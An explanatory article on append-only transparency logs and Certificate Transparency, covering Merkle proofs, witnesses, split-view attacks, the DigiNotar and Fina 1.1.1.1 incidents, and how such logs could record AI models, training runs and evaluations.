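# Append-only transparency logs for AI models, training runs and evaluations

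## How an append-only log works and what it can prove

A transparency log is a public record that can only be added to at the end. Its keeper cannot secretly change or remove an entry, because outsiders hold enough information to notice. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and software projects use them to publish signatures on their releases. More recently, companies and researchers have started to log the fingerprints of AI models, the steps of training runs and the results of safety tests. The parties to an international agreement on AI might use the same technique so that they need to trust one another less. How much less depends on what a log can prove.

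Suppose a developer in one country announces "this is the model we tested", and a government elsewhere, which cannot see into the developer's data centres, has to decide whether to believe it. The announcement contains three claims, any of which could be false on its own: that the test took place, that it gave the reported result, and that the model now in service is the one tested.

The traditional solution is for both sides to accept a trusted person or body as an inspector, who examines the model and the test records and reports back. An inspector can judge things that cannot be reduced to a formula, such as whether the test was any good. But the developer has to show its secrets to the inspector, and a government that did not take part in the inspection has only the inspector's word.

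A much stricter method is a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a computation ran as claimed and does not reveal the secret inputs. For instance, the developer could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint reached a particular score on a fixed set of questions, and the government would not have to trust the developer about that computation. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the test itself, and the proof covers only the computation specified, so a developer could give a valid proof of a high score on easy questions.

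The developer enters a record in a public log at the time of the test, and anyone can hold the developer to it afterwards. This requires neither on-site inspection nor trust in the log's keeper. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a design in which auditors can challenge an untrusted keeper to prove that it has behaved correctly. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes logs as a way to bring accountability to a system that one party runs. People can still lie in a log, but the lie becomes a permanent public statement that somebody may or may not catch.

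### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestations

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-256 turns any file, from one line of text to hundreds of gigabytes of model weights (the numbers, set by training, that define the model), into 32 bytes. Any change to the file changes those bytes, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model and keep the model secret, and anyone who later obtains the file can recompute the hash and compare. Hashes can show that two files are identical but not that they are similar, because even five more minutes of training gives a model a completely different hash.

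A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a log, signatures matter mostly because the signer cannot later disown a statement without claiming that somebody stole the key.

Sometimes a record has to stay secret for a while. Publishing its plain hash is risky if the record has only a few possible values. If a report contains only "passed" or "failed", for example, an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. A salted commitment prevents this. The developer appends a long random number to the record, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Nobody can guess the random number, so the hash doesn't reveal the record. Later the developer opens the commitment by disclosing the record and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. The developer cannot substitute a different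 record then, but it can decline to open the commitment.

A hash identifies a file but does not show whether a given server is running it. Attestation addresses this with a statement, signed by a key inside protected hardware, about which software ran there. An outsider who has the hash of the approved software can compare it with the hash in the attestation. The comparison is only as reliable as the hardware and the software, and *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors.

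### A tree of eight entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks every later link. But checking that an early entry belongs to the chain requires going through every entry after it, which is impractical with a billion entries. Logs instead use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which changing any entry changes the single top hash, called the root.

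Suppose a log has eight entries, each a record that a developer submitted. The operator hashes each entry to get *h1* to *h8*, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Below, *h1-4* is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

```
                      root
                /              \
           h1-4                  h5-8
          /    \                /    \
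       h1-2    h3-4          h5-6    h7-8
       /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
      h1  h2  h3  h4        h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Fifteen hash computations build the whole tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for logs of web certificates, requires the operator to put a zero byte in front of every entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value one in front of every pair of hashes. Without those markers, an attacker could pass off a pair of inner hashes as an entry, and the hashes would still match.

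Suppose a government has the root and wants to know whether entry 3, the hash of a model, is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: *h4*, *h1-2* and *h5-8*. The government hashes entry 3 to get *h3*, combines *h3* with *h4* to get *h3-4*, combines *h1-2* with *h3-4* to get *h1-4*, and combines *h1-4* with *h5-8*. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake the proof for an entry that is not there, the operator would have to find a second input that gives a known hash, which nobody can do with SHA-256.

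A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the government saved the root, *h1-4*, when the log had four entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The operator needs to send only *h5-8*, the root of the new half. The government combines *h1-4* with *h5-8* and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash and the comparison would fail.

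Growing from four entries to eight is a convenient case because the old tree is the left half of the new one. For growth from three entries to eight, the proof needs four hashes (*h3*, *h4*, *h1-2* and *h5-8*). The government first rebuilds the old three-entry root from *h1-2* and *h3*, checks it against the one it saved, and then uses all four hashes to rebuild the new root. According to Laurie and his co-authors, the proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, plus one.

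These proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds one hash to them. An inclusion proof in a log of about a billion (2^30) entries has 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Consistency proofs save even more data. CONIKS, a directory of users' encryption keys, has no efficient consistency proof, so every user must recheck their own entry in every new version. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu and colleagues, 2018) calculates that with a billion users, of whom 0.001% change a key each day, the CONIKS server would have to send 111 gigabytes per second.

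This construction works for any binary data, as Laurie and his co-authors point out. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, has since set out a common design for logging signed statements in any supply chain.

### The split view, and what witnesses do about it

Outsiders check both proofs against a root that the operator publishes in a signed tree head, a statement of the log's current size and root. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, notes that because of the signature, the operator cannot deny issuing a tree head once somebody has a copy.

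A log's operator can mount a split-view attack by keeping two versions of the log, signing both, and showing each to a different audience. Suppose both versions agree on entries 1 to 4, but entry 5 is the hash of a model with a hidden flaw in the version that the developer's customers see, and the hash of a clean model in the version that auditors see. Both groups receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each version is a properly kept log. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, observe that this attack always succeeds if people talk only to the operator. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede that, for the same reason, users of their certificate logs must treat each log as a trusted third party, even though the system was supposed to remove the need for one.

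A customer and an auditor can expose the attack by comparing their signed tree heads and finding two of the same size with different roots. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues) calls such a pair the only perfect evidence that a log has misbehaved. It proposes that browsers and web servers pass tree heads to one another in their ordinary traffic, an approach known as gossip. Five years later, Meiklejohn and her colleagues cited an assessment that almost nobody had deployed a gossip scheme.

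A witness is an independent party that compares a log's tree heads on everyone's behalf. It stores the latest tree head it has seen from the log and countersigns a new one only if the new log extends the old. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the operator sends its new tree head, the size of the tree head that the witness last countersigned, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the old size with its own record and verifies the proof. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical. The witness then saves the new tree head and returns its countersignature. It must check and save in a single step. Otherwise, if it handled two requests at once, it could end up storing the older of two tree heads it had signed, and a dishonest operator could then get it to countersign a conflicting branch.

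An honest witness will countersign only one branch of the split view above. Once it has countersigned the customers' version at eight entries, it will refuse the auditors' version at eight entries because the roots differ. It will also refuse the auditors' version at any larger size, because no valid consistency proof connects that version to the tree head the witness has stored. Witnessing takes little storage or computation. In the design of Meiklejohn and colleagues, a stored tree head takes 112 bytes, and a desktop processor checked a consistency proof in about six microseconds.

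According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's countersignature means only that, at a given time, the signed tree was the largest consistent tree the witness had observed for that log. The witness has not read the entries and does not vouch for them.

### How many witnesses have to be honest

One witness may be corrupt, so a careful user demands several countersignatures. How many is enough follows from a short count. Let there be *n* witnesses, let every user require *k* countersignatures, and let *d* of the witnesses be dishonest, meaning that they will sign anything. To keep up two versions of the log the operator needs *k* countersignatures on each, 2*k* in all. An honest witness signs one version only, so the honest witnesses supply at most *n* − *d*. The dishonest ones sign both and supply 2*d*. The operator can therefore gather *n* + *d* countersignatures at most, and a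 split view is impossible exactly when

2*k* > *n* + *d*.

Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their protocol, where users need 2*F* + 1 countersignatures if *F* of the 3*F* + 1 witnesses are dishonest. Niels Möller worked out the same condition in 2023 on the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project, and warned that a rule can be much weaker than it seems. For example, a rule requiring countersignatures from five of eight witnesses is safe only if at least seven of them are honest.

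| Countersignatures required | Dishonest witnesses the rule withstands | Witnesses that can refuse or go offline before the log stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 15 of 15 | 14 | 0 |

The last column shows why logs don't require every witness to sign. If all fifteen must sign, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, but any one witness can freeze the log by refusing. Tolerating *d* witnesses that might sign everything or sign nothing takes more than 3*d* witnesses in total, so a log needs at least four to tolerate one. This assumes the honest witnesses never go offline, which Meiklejohn and colleagues consider unrealistic, so in practice a log needs a few more.

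Several witnesses may become dishonest together, which the condition doesn't account for. When Dahlberg (2025) suggested a rule of eight out of fifteen for one of Sigsum's logs, Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and a single witness could maintain a split view undetected, though he still thought the rule a reasonable start. The witnesses were identical hardware devices, and the easiest attack on them was probably a malicious software update, which could compromise all fifteen as easily as one. Because one organisation controls all fifteen keys, the devices are closer to one witness than to fifteen. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* acknowledges that the reputation of these devices, the ArmoredWitness network, rests entirely on the team that operates it.

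A stolen witness key is also hard to notice, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes a prototype that uses attestation to guard against key theft. The witness runs in protected hardware in Google's cloud, which releases the signing key only to software with an approved hash. Anyone can read that software's source code. Users then need to trust the witness's operator less, but they need to trust Google and AMD, which makes the processor, more. That may be a good trade for a software project, but a government that distrusts American companies would not consider it one.

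### Who does what

Witnesses check that the log stays append-only, but a working system needs four other roles. The submitter, such as a certificate authority (a company that issues website certificates) or an AI developer with a model hash, creates a record and sends it to the log. The log operator appends the record to the tree and signs tree heads. A monitor reads the entries and looks for ones that should not be there. Finally, some party has to refuse items that are not in the log, as a browser can refuse a certificate, because otherwise a dishonest submitter would have no reason to log anything incriminating.

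One organisation can hold several of these roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose, such as an operator that is its own only witness. Users are safe only if the monitors see the same log as they do, and the proof by Meiklejohn and colleagues covers this only when users and monitors rely on the same witnesses. An operator might also keep monitors on an old version of the log while users move to a newer one. The witness protocol lists this as an unsolved problem, and one idea under discussion is for monitors to collect more countersignatures than ordinary users do.

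To find out whether anyone can fill the monitor's role, transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* suggests writing down who makes a claim, who acts on it and who can check it. For web certificates, the certificate authority claims that it may issue a certificate for a domain, the browser acts on the claim, and the domain's owner can easily check it, because owners know which certificates they ordered. For AI models, a developer might claim that a model scored 40% on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a government might act on that claim. But checking it takes the model's weights, the test and the computers to run it, and usually only the developer has all of them.

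### What a log proves, and the two things it does not

A well-witnessed log proves that a record existed by a certain time, given by the timestamps on the witnesses' countersignatures. The record can be years older than its entry. The log also proves the order of its entries. If the test plan is entry 3 and the test result is entry 6, the developer logged the plan first and cannot rearrange them after seeing the score. Nobody can alter a record unnoticed, because the change would break the consistency proofs that witnesses and monitors check.

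A log cannot prove that its entries are true. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that "Lies can also be recorded in logs", and a false test result gets an inclusion proof as valid as an honest one's. The same page compares a log to the security cameras in a shop, which record every theft but prevent none if nobody watches the footage. If a former employee or a leaked file later contradicts an entry, the log does stop the developer from claiming to have reported something else, but that evidence has to come from outside the log.

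A log alone cannot prove completeness, meaning that everything that should have been logged was logged. The tree commits the operator only to the entries it contains, so it provides no evidence about records that nobody submitted. Salted commitments have a similar but smaller problem. A developer could commit to ten test reports and open only the three favorable ones, but the seven unopened commitments would stay public, so others could ask about them.

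A web certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so a browser that insists on logging can force nearly every certificate that matters into the open. Some AI records can be enforced in a similar way. For example, customers' software can check that a downloaded model's hash is in the log before using the model. Training runs are harder to enforce because a developer can train a model and use it internally without presenting anything to a party that could refuse it. If the developer logs nothing, the log looks the same as if the run had never happened. Detecting the omission requires information from outside the log, such as a count of the chips in a data centre or an employee willing to talk.

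## Certificate Transparency: the public record of web certificates

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. Hundreds of certificate authorities can sign certificates, and a signature from any of them is valid for any site. Before public logging, only the people deceived by a rogue certificate received it, and the site's real owner had no list of certificates to look at. Certificate Transparency, which all major browsers now support, records certificates in public logs that site owners can consult.

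### The DigiNotar break-in

A 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, showed how much damage the lack of such a list could do. An independent auditor examined the company every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the security firm Fox-IT. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that their list was incomplete.

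DigiNotar's staff noticed the attack on 19 July, when a routine test found certificates that did not match the company's records. They revoked those they could find, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem. But they had missed a certificate that was valid for every address directly under google.com. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google to users, almost all of them in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from his browser on a Google help forum. Chrome had displayed the warning because it ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. The standard check would have accepted the certificate. The rogue certificate reached browsers at 298,140 internet addresses. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

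Nobody established the full list of certificates that the intruder had issued. DigiNotar kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. They also found serial numbers that matched no official record. Because a genuine certificate might have had a forged duplicate, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, and DigiNotar revoked nearly all of them.

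Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the first specification of Certificate Transparency in June 2013. In their design, the certificates that authorities issue go into logs that other organisations can copy and check, so an intruder cannot erase the evidence. Any website's owner can also read the entries. The logs in use today still follow this version. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) knows of no implementation of the later version 2.0.

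### One certificate, step by step

Suppose a clinic orders a 90-day certificate for clinic.example. The certificate authority checks that the clinic controls the domain, then signs a precertificate, a draft that has the planned certificate's contents but that browsers do not accept. The authority needs this draft because the final certificate must contain receipts from the logs, which the logs have to issue before that certificate exists.

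The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log's operator checks that the precertificate traces back to an authority the operator recognises, then returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the entry to the log within a set period, the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours. The authority can therefore issue the certificate without waiting for the operator to update the tree. It copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the clinic.

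When a patient visits the site, the browser checks the authority's signature, the expiry date and the promises. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs promises from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. The promises must come from at least two operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in service. The browser does not check with any log that the entry is there. A promise is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof because it shows only that an operator committed to adding the entry.

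Meanwhile, monitors download the logs and search them. One monitoring company, SSLMate, keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). If the clinic has signed up with a monitor, it gets an alert about certificates that name its domain. If the clinic did not order one of them, it can ask the issuing authority to revoke it. The authority cannot deny having issued the certificate, because the logged precertificate carries the authority's signature.

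If this system had existed in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder's two obvious options would have been to leave the google.com certificate out of the logs, in which case browsers would have rejected it, or to log it, in which case Google could have found it within about a day. In reality, the public warning came seven weeks after the first rogue certificate. Detection depends on owners checking the logs, and some don't. Unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service, were in the logs for over a year before anybody noticed.

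### Why the authorities comply

According to DigiCert (2026), Google has required logging since 2015 for Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities check the applicant's legal identity most thoroughly. In April 2018 it extended the requirement to the other kinds. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), a notice to US federal agencies, gives 24 July 2018 as the date when Chrome 68 and later versions began rejecting any publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April without proof of logging.

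This penalty needs no investigation or hearing. Visitors to the site see an error page, the site's owner complains, and the authority has to fix the problem or lose the customer. The penalty also applies to honest mistakes. In early December 2025 Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, found 16 authorities that had just issued certificates which some or all of the main browsers would reject. Most of them had used logs that were not yet fully accepted by both Chrome and Apple. One, Cybertrust Japan, had left out a field when copying the promises into its certificates, which invalidated the logs' signatures. A week after Ayer's first public warning, only five of the 16 had fixed their systems.

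None of the 16 had to publish an incident report, because issuing an unlogged certificate broke no rule. Some authorities deliberately issued them for customers who wanted to keep a domain name private and did not need the certificate to work in a browser. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every authority that Chrome trusts to log each precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. Logging the final certificate as well is recommended but not required. An authority that breaks the rule must report the failure publicly, and Google may remove it from Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

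The new rule covers certificates that never reach a browser, where the old penalty had no force. It is harder to enforce, because nothing rejects an unlogged certificate that two companies use between their own servers. A breach comes to light only if an auditor, an employee or a customer finds the certificate. The deterrent therefore has to come from the severity of the punishment, since a public authority loses most of its business if Chrome stops trusting it.

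### What the logs caught

Logging has revealed problems at many authorities, many of which did not know about them, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a page of documentation for Chrome's developers. The best-known case is Symantec, which Treitz cites as a success for the system. In 2015 Symantec, then one of the biggest authorities, issued certificates for Google's domains that Google had not requested, and the certificates turned up in the logs.

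The log entries were traceable to Symantec, and Google knew that it had not ordered the certificates, which left little to dispute. Google set out its response in October 2015. In September 2017, after more improper certificates had come to light, it announced a plan for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. Symantec therefore faced the same commercial penalty as DigiNotar, but on the basis of public records and without a mass attack on users first.

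The case was unusually favourable, though. Google owned the domains, so it could recognise the certificates as false, and it made the browser, so it could punish the company responsible. The clinic from the example could also recognise false certificates for its own domain, but it would have to take its evidence to a browser maker and hope for action. Treitz places everything after detection outside the protocol. In this case, Google used the evidence from the logs to make the judgement and impose the penalty.

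### When a log breaks

Logs can also fail. On 9 July 2025, Google announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) that Yeti 2025, one of DigiCert's logs, had suffered "unrecoverable errors" and that Chrome would retire it. The announcement did not give the cause. The protection against tampering that makes a log useful can also make such errors impossible to repair. Once an operator has signed a root, a repair to the entries underneath looks the same as tampering to an outsider.

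Chrome stopped counting new promises from Yeti 2025 after 24 July. A certificate with one earlier promise from Yeti and one from another operator's log kept working, because Chrome still counts a retired log's old promises towards the required number as long as at least one other promise comes from a log in service. Owners did not have to do anything if their certificates carried the promises inside them, as is usual. If the second log had failed too, the certificate would have stopped working, so Ibarra Lopez suggested that authorities might want to reissue the affected certificates anyway. Each log accepts only certificates whose expiry dates fall within a set period, typically six months long, so a broken log affects only those certificates.

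*Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of another failure that month, at Cloudflare. Eighteen hours after Cloudflare applied to have its five new Raio logs accepted by Chrome and Apple, two consecutive storage failures triggered a software bug in one of them, and the log kept running with some of its data missing. Cloudflare's monitor recorded the error within the hour but sent no alert. Ayer discovered the missing data from outside the company. Google passed on the report the next day, and Cloudflare withdrew its applications 34 minutes later. No publicly trusted certificate depended on the log, because the browsers had not yet accepted it. Cloudflare fixed the bug and replaced the broken log with an empty one.

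Three weeks later Ayer reported another fault. For some entries, Raio had stored an incomplete chain of certificates linking the entry to its authority. This time Cloudflare rewrote the files it had already published, after Google's team agreed to the plan. Cloudflare could do this because the tree's hashes did not cover that field. The repair was harmless, but it shows that the append-only guarantee applies only to the data that goes into the hash. The designers of a log for AI test reports would have to decide which parts of each report to hash, because an operator could later change the rest without invalidating any proof.

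### Who would notice a dishonest log

A dishonest log operator could mount a split-view attack or, more simply, sign a promise to log a certificate and never log it. In either case the victim's browser accepts a rogue certificate that the site's owner cannot find. Few of the protections against this are in use. Treitz found no browser that asks the logs for inclusion proofs. Requesting them would slow browsing and reveal to the log operator which sites each person visits. Firefox and Safari check only the signed promises.

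For users who opt in, Chrome also sends a random selection of the certificates they encounter to a Google-run monitor, which checks that the promised entries are in the logs. According to its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google also tests the logs directly to confirm that they are "append-only and consistent from every point of view". This is difficult to confirm in full. Treitz points out that a monitor downloads all the entries while an ordinary user would ask for one proof, so a dishonest operator could tell them apart and answer them differently.

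Treitz's paper, published in September 2026, uses Tamarin to assess how much protection this gives. Tamarin is a program that automatically searches for attacks on security protocols, or proves that none exist, assuming that the attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. The paper examines whether the available evidence always identifies everybody responsible, and nobody innocent, when a browser accepts a false certificate. The answer depends on which parties are honest.

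| Arrangement | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify a guilty authority | Can an honest monitor catch a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | The monitor and the logs | No |
| With Chrome's auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| With users passing on signed tree heads | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

In the first arrangement, a corrupt log can hide the rogue certificate from the monitor, leaving no evidence against anyone. Auditing solves this because the user's browser sends in the certificate, which carries the authority's signature, along with the logs' promises. The signature is evidence against the authority, and an unkept promise is evidence against the log. A signed tree head contains neither, so if users only pass on tree heads, a monitor can catch a log that contradicts itself but cannot tell whether the missing certificate was false.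 A log could also cause a false alarm by hiding a legitimate certificate. Similarly, a log of AI records would provide evidence only against parties whose signatures appear in the data that outsiders can see.

These guarantees cover only the certificates that Chrome audits. Random auditing defends much better against mass surveillance than against attacks on a few chosen people. If browsers audit each certificate they receive with probability *p*, and the attacker uses a rogue certificate *n* times, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, auditing would almost certainly catch an attack on the scale of DigiNotar, with about 300,000 victims, but would have only a 1% chance of catching an attack on 100 selected people.

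For everyone else, safety depends on the log operators. Chrome and Firefox accept logs from seven operators, and Safari from eight, but a certificate needs promises from only two. An attacker who controls an authority can choose the two that are easiest to corrupt. Treitz calculates that at least six of the seven, or seven of the eight, must be honest or unwilling to collude. Adding an operator makes the system more robust against breakdowns but gives the attacker another candidate, unless browsers also require more promises.

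Auditing also requires trust in the monitor. If Google's monitor ignored a rogue certificate, nobody else could tell whether the monitor had received it. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the monitor gives the user a signed receipt, which the site's owner could later use as evidence against the monitor. In the model, this makes authorities, logs and monitors all accountable, but the whole analysis assumes that somebody knows which certificates are genuine.

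### Running costs and newer designs

The proofs are tiny, but storing the entries is expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, puts the cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at nearly seven figures a year. Each log was stored in a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and a test log failed when it reached a 16-terabyte limit. Monitors that tried to download everything repeatedly overloaded the databases. Operators responded by slowing the monitors down, which delayed the discovery of rogue certificates. Several important logs also exceeded the promised merge delay.

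In 2023, Valsorda proposed a cheaper design called a static log, which publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, that each contain up to 256 hashes or entries. A full tile never changes, so the operator can put it in cheap storage and let caches serve copies. Readers assemble the proofs themselves. In a log of a billion entries, any inclusion proof requires four tiles of hashes, each no larger than 8 kilobytes. The operator also adds each certificate to the tree before returning the promise, which makes the authority wait briefly but practically removes the merge delay.

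Google has accepted applications from static logs since April 2025 and allows them a merge delay of at most one minute. Let's Encrypt announced that it would stop writing to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. By December 2025, according to agwa.name, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 were static. Most of the expense of running certificate logs comes from volume, as authorities issue billions of certificates a year. A log of model hashes or test results would be smaller by many orders of magnitude, so the money would go to the people who run and read it.

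A more radical redesign is on the way because quantum computers could break the signatures in use today. A current signature can be as short as 64 bytes, while ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements thought to resist quantum computers, needs 2,420. A certificate carries its own signature and at least two signed promises, so *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an overhead of 7,260 bytes per connection, even with a shorter chain of certificates than usual. The logs would also grow, because their entries contain keys and signatures.

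In their design, which was still a draft in July 2026, an authority keeps its own log and certifies an entry by adding it, instead of signing a certificate and then sending it to somebody else's log. Other organisations, which the draft calls cosigners, check that the log is append-only and countersign it, as witnesses do. Some may also keep a full copy. The website's certificate consists of the entry, an inclusion proof and the countersignatures. Browsers that already hold recent hashes of the log can accept a smaller version without signatures. Entries contain a hash of the website's key instead of the key, and operators may delete entries that expired long ago.

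The draft's stated purpose is to reduce size, but its change to the evidence matters more here. Today a browser accepts a promise of future logging, which a log operator can break. A Merkle Tree Certificate contains proof that the entry is already in a tree that the cosigners have countersigned, so a browser will not accept an unlogged certificate. The design still depends on honest cosigners and attentive monitors, as any witnessed log does.

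### Host names in public

Everything in the logs is public, including server names. If a company orders a certificate for a server named after an unannounced product, anyone who reads the logs learns the name. DigiCert reports that some customers kept certificates out of the logs for branding, privacy or network security reasons. It removed that option on 1 June 2026, ahead of Google's deadline.

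While developing Certificate Transparency, engineers considered several ways to hide names in the logs. According to Google, none of them balanced the wishes of owners who wanted secrecy against those of other owners and the risks to users. Monitors search by name, so hiding a name from competitors can also hide it from someone looking for a forged certificate. Chrome supports no method of hiding names, and Google has no plans to add one. An owner can order a wildcard certificate, which covers all the names directly under a domain without listing them, or use a private authority that browsers do not trust by default. AI developers would face a harder choice, because their records contain far more sensitive information than server names, and a private record is no use to the outsiders who were supposed to read it.

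### The list of accepted logs

Certificate Transparency has shifted trust from hundreds of authorities to a handful of log operators, and the browser makers choose those operators. Google adds new logs to Chrome's list after a period of testing, and its log policy lets it remove one "at any time, and for any reason". Mozilla recognises the logs on Google's list and tells operators to apply to Google's programme, and Microsoft's Edge uses the same list. Apple keeps its own list but, unlike Google, has no public bug tracker. When two of DigiCert's logs were missing from Apple's list in December 2025, Ayer had no way to find out why.

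Websites cannot avoid Google's choices either. They must present a certificate before they know which browser a visitor is using, so every public site needs one that Chrome accepts. Treitz concludes that Google essentially decides which logs are trusted, even for other browsers, and notes that Google's own logs are among them. Google had even more power before April 2022, because every certificate had to carry a promise from a log that Google ran. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the end of that rule, and two promises from different operators are now enough.

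Chrome also depends on Google to keep the list up to date. A copy of Chrome that has received no update to the list for 70 days stops enforcing logging altogether. Google argues that this guarantees new logs can come into use within a fixed time, without old browsers rejecting valid certificates. However, a neglected computer, or one whose updates an attacker has blocked for ten weeks, accepts unlogged certificates without a warning. The rule can also delay Google's own logs. In 2025 Google's staff set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one for two new logs, which joined the list 40 days late, and authorities could not safely rely on them until 27 December.

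## The 1.1.1.1 certificates: recorded in public and unnoticed for over a year

Certificate Transparency relies on site owners to notice false certificates for their sites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to public logs, but Cloudflare only learned of them in September 2025, from people outside the company, even though it runs both certificate logs and a monitor. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) is a frank account of what went wrong.

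Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, translates names such as clinic.example into numerical addresses. A device can't look up names until it reaches the resolver, so it connects directly to the numerical address, and the resolver's certificate has to contain that address. An impersonator could see which sites a person looks up and send back false addresses. About 60% of the queries that reach 1.1.1.1 are unencrypted and involve no certificate, so the danger was to people who had chosen encryption.

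An attacker would have needed the private key for one of the certificates, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

### Eighteen months of test certificates

Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates to test its own systems, and their contents fit that explanation. They also covered names such as test1.hr and testssl.finatest.hr, most of which nobody had registered, and one certificate listed a fictional company, "TEST D.D." But even in a test, an authority must check that the applicant controls every name and address in a certificate before signing it.

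Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It revoked four others within five minutes of issuing them. The remaining seven stayed valid for anywhere from nine days to more than three months. On 6 November 2024 Fina revoked three of them within five minutes, so someone there seems to have known about them ten months before Cloudflare did. It then issued six more in 2025.

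| Time in September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st, 05:23 | Somebody posts about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum |
| 2nd, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and misjudges it |
| 3rd, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report the same way and misjudges that too |
| 3rd, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report from a public mailing list |
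| 3rd, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident, and eight minutes later notifies Fina and Microsoft |
| 3rd, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4th, 06:33 | Fina finishes revoking the certificates |

The two misjudged reports caused a delay of about 30 hours, which is short compared with the eighteen months that passed before anybody sent a report.

### How a monitoring company missed its own certificates

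Cloudflare listed three failures. Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its staff had not set up enough filtering of the alerts for ordinary names, and Cloudflare had too many names and certificates for them to review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

Only the gap in coverage explains why no alert arrived, since 1.1.1.1 was the only thing in the certificates that belonged to Cloudflare. But an alert might not have helped much, because it would have arrived among many messages about legitimate certificates, which staff were already failing to read. After the case became known, Cloudflare checked every logged certificate for its names and found no other unauthorised ones, so such a check was feasible.

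### Why Cloudflare called the detection lucky

Browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, but most DNS software does not require it. Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and DNS software that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. Cloudflare therefore called the detection "a lucky one".

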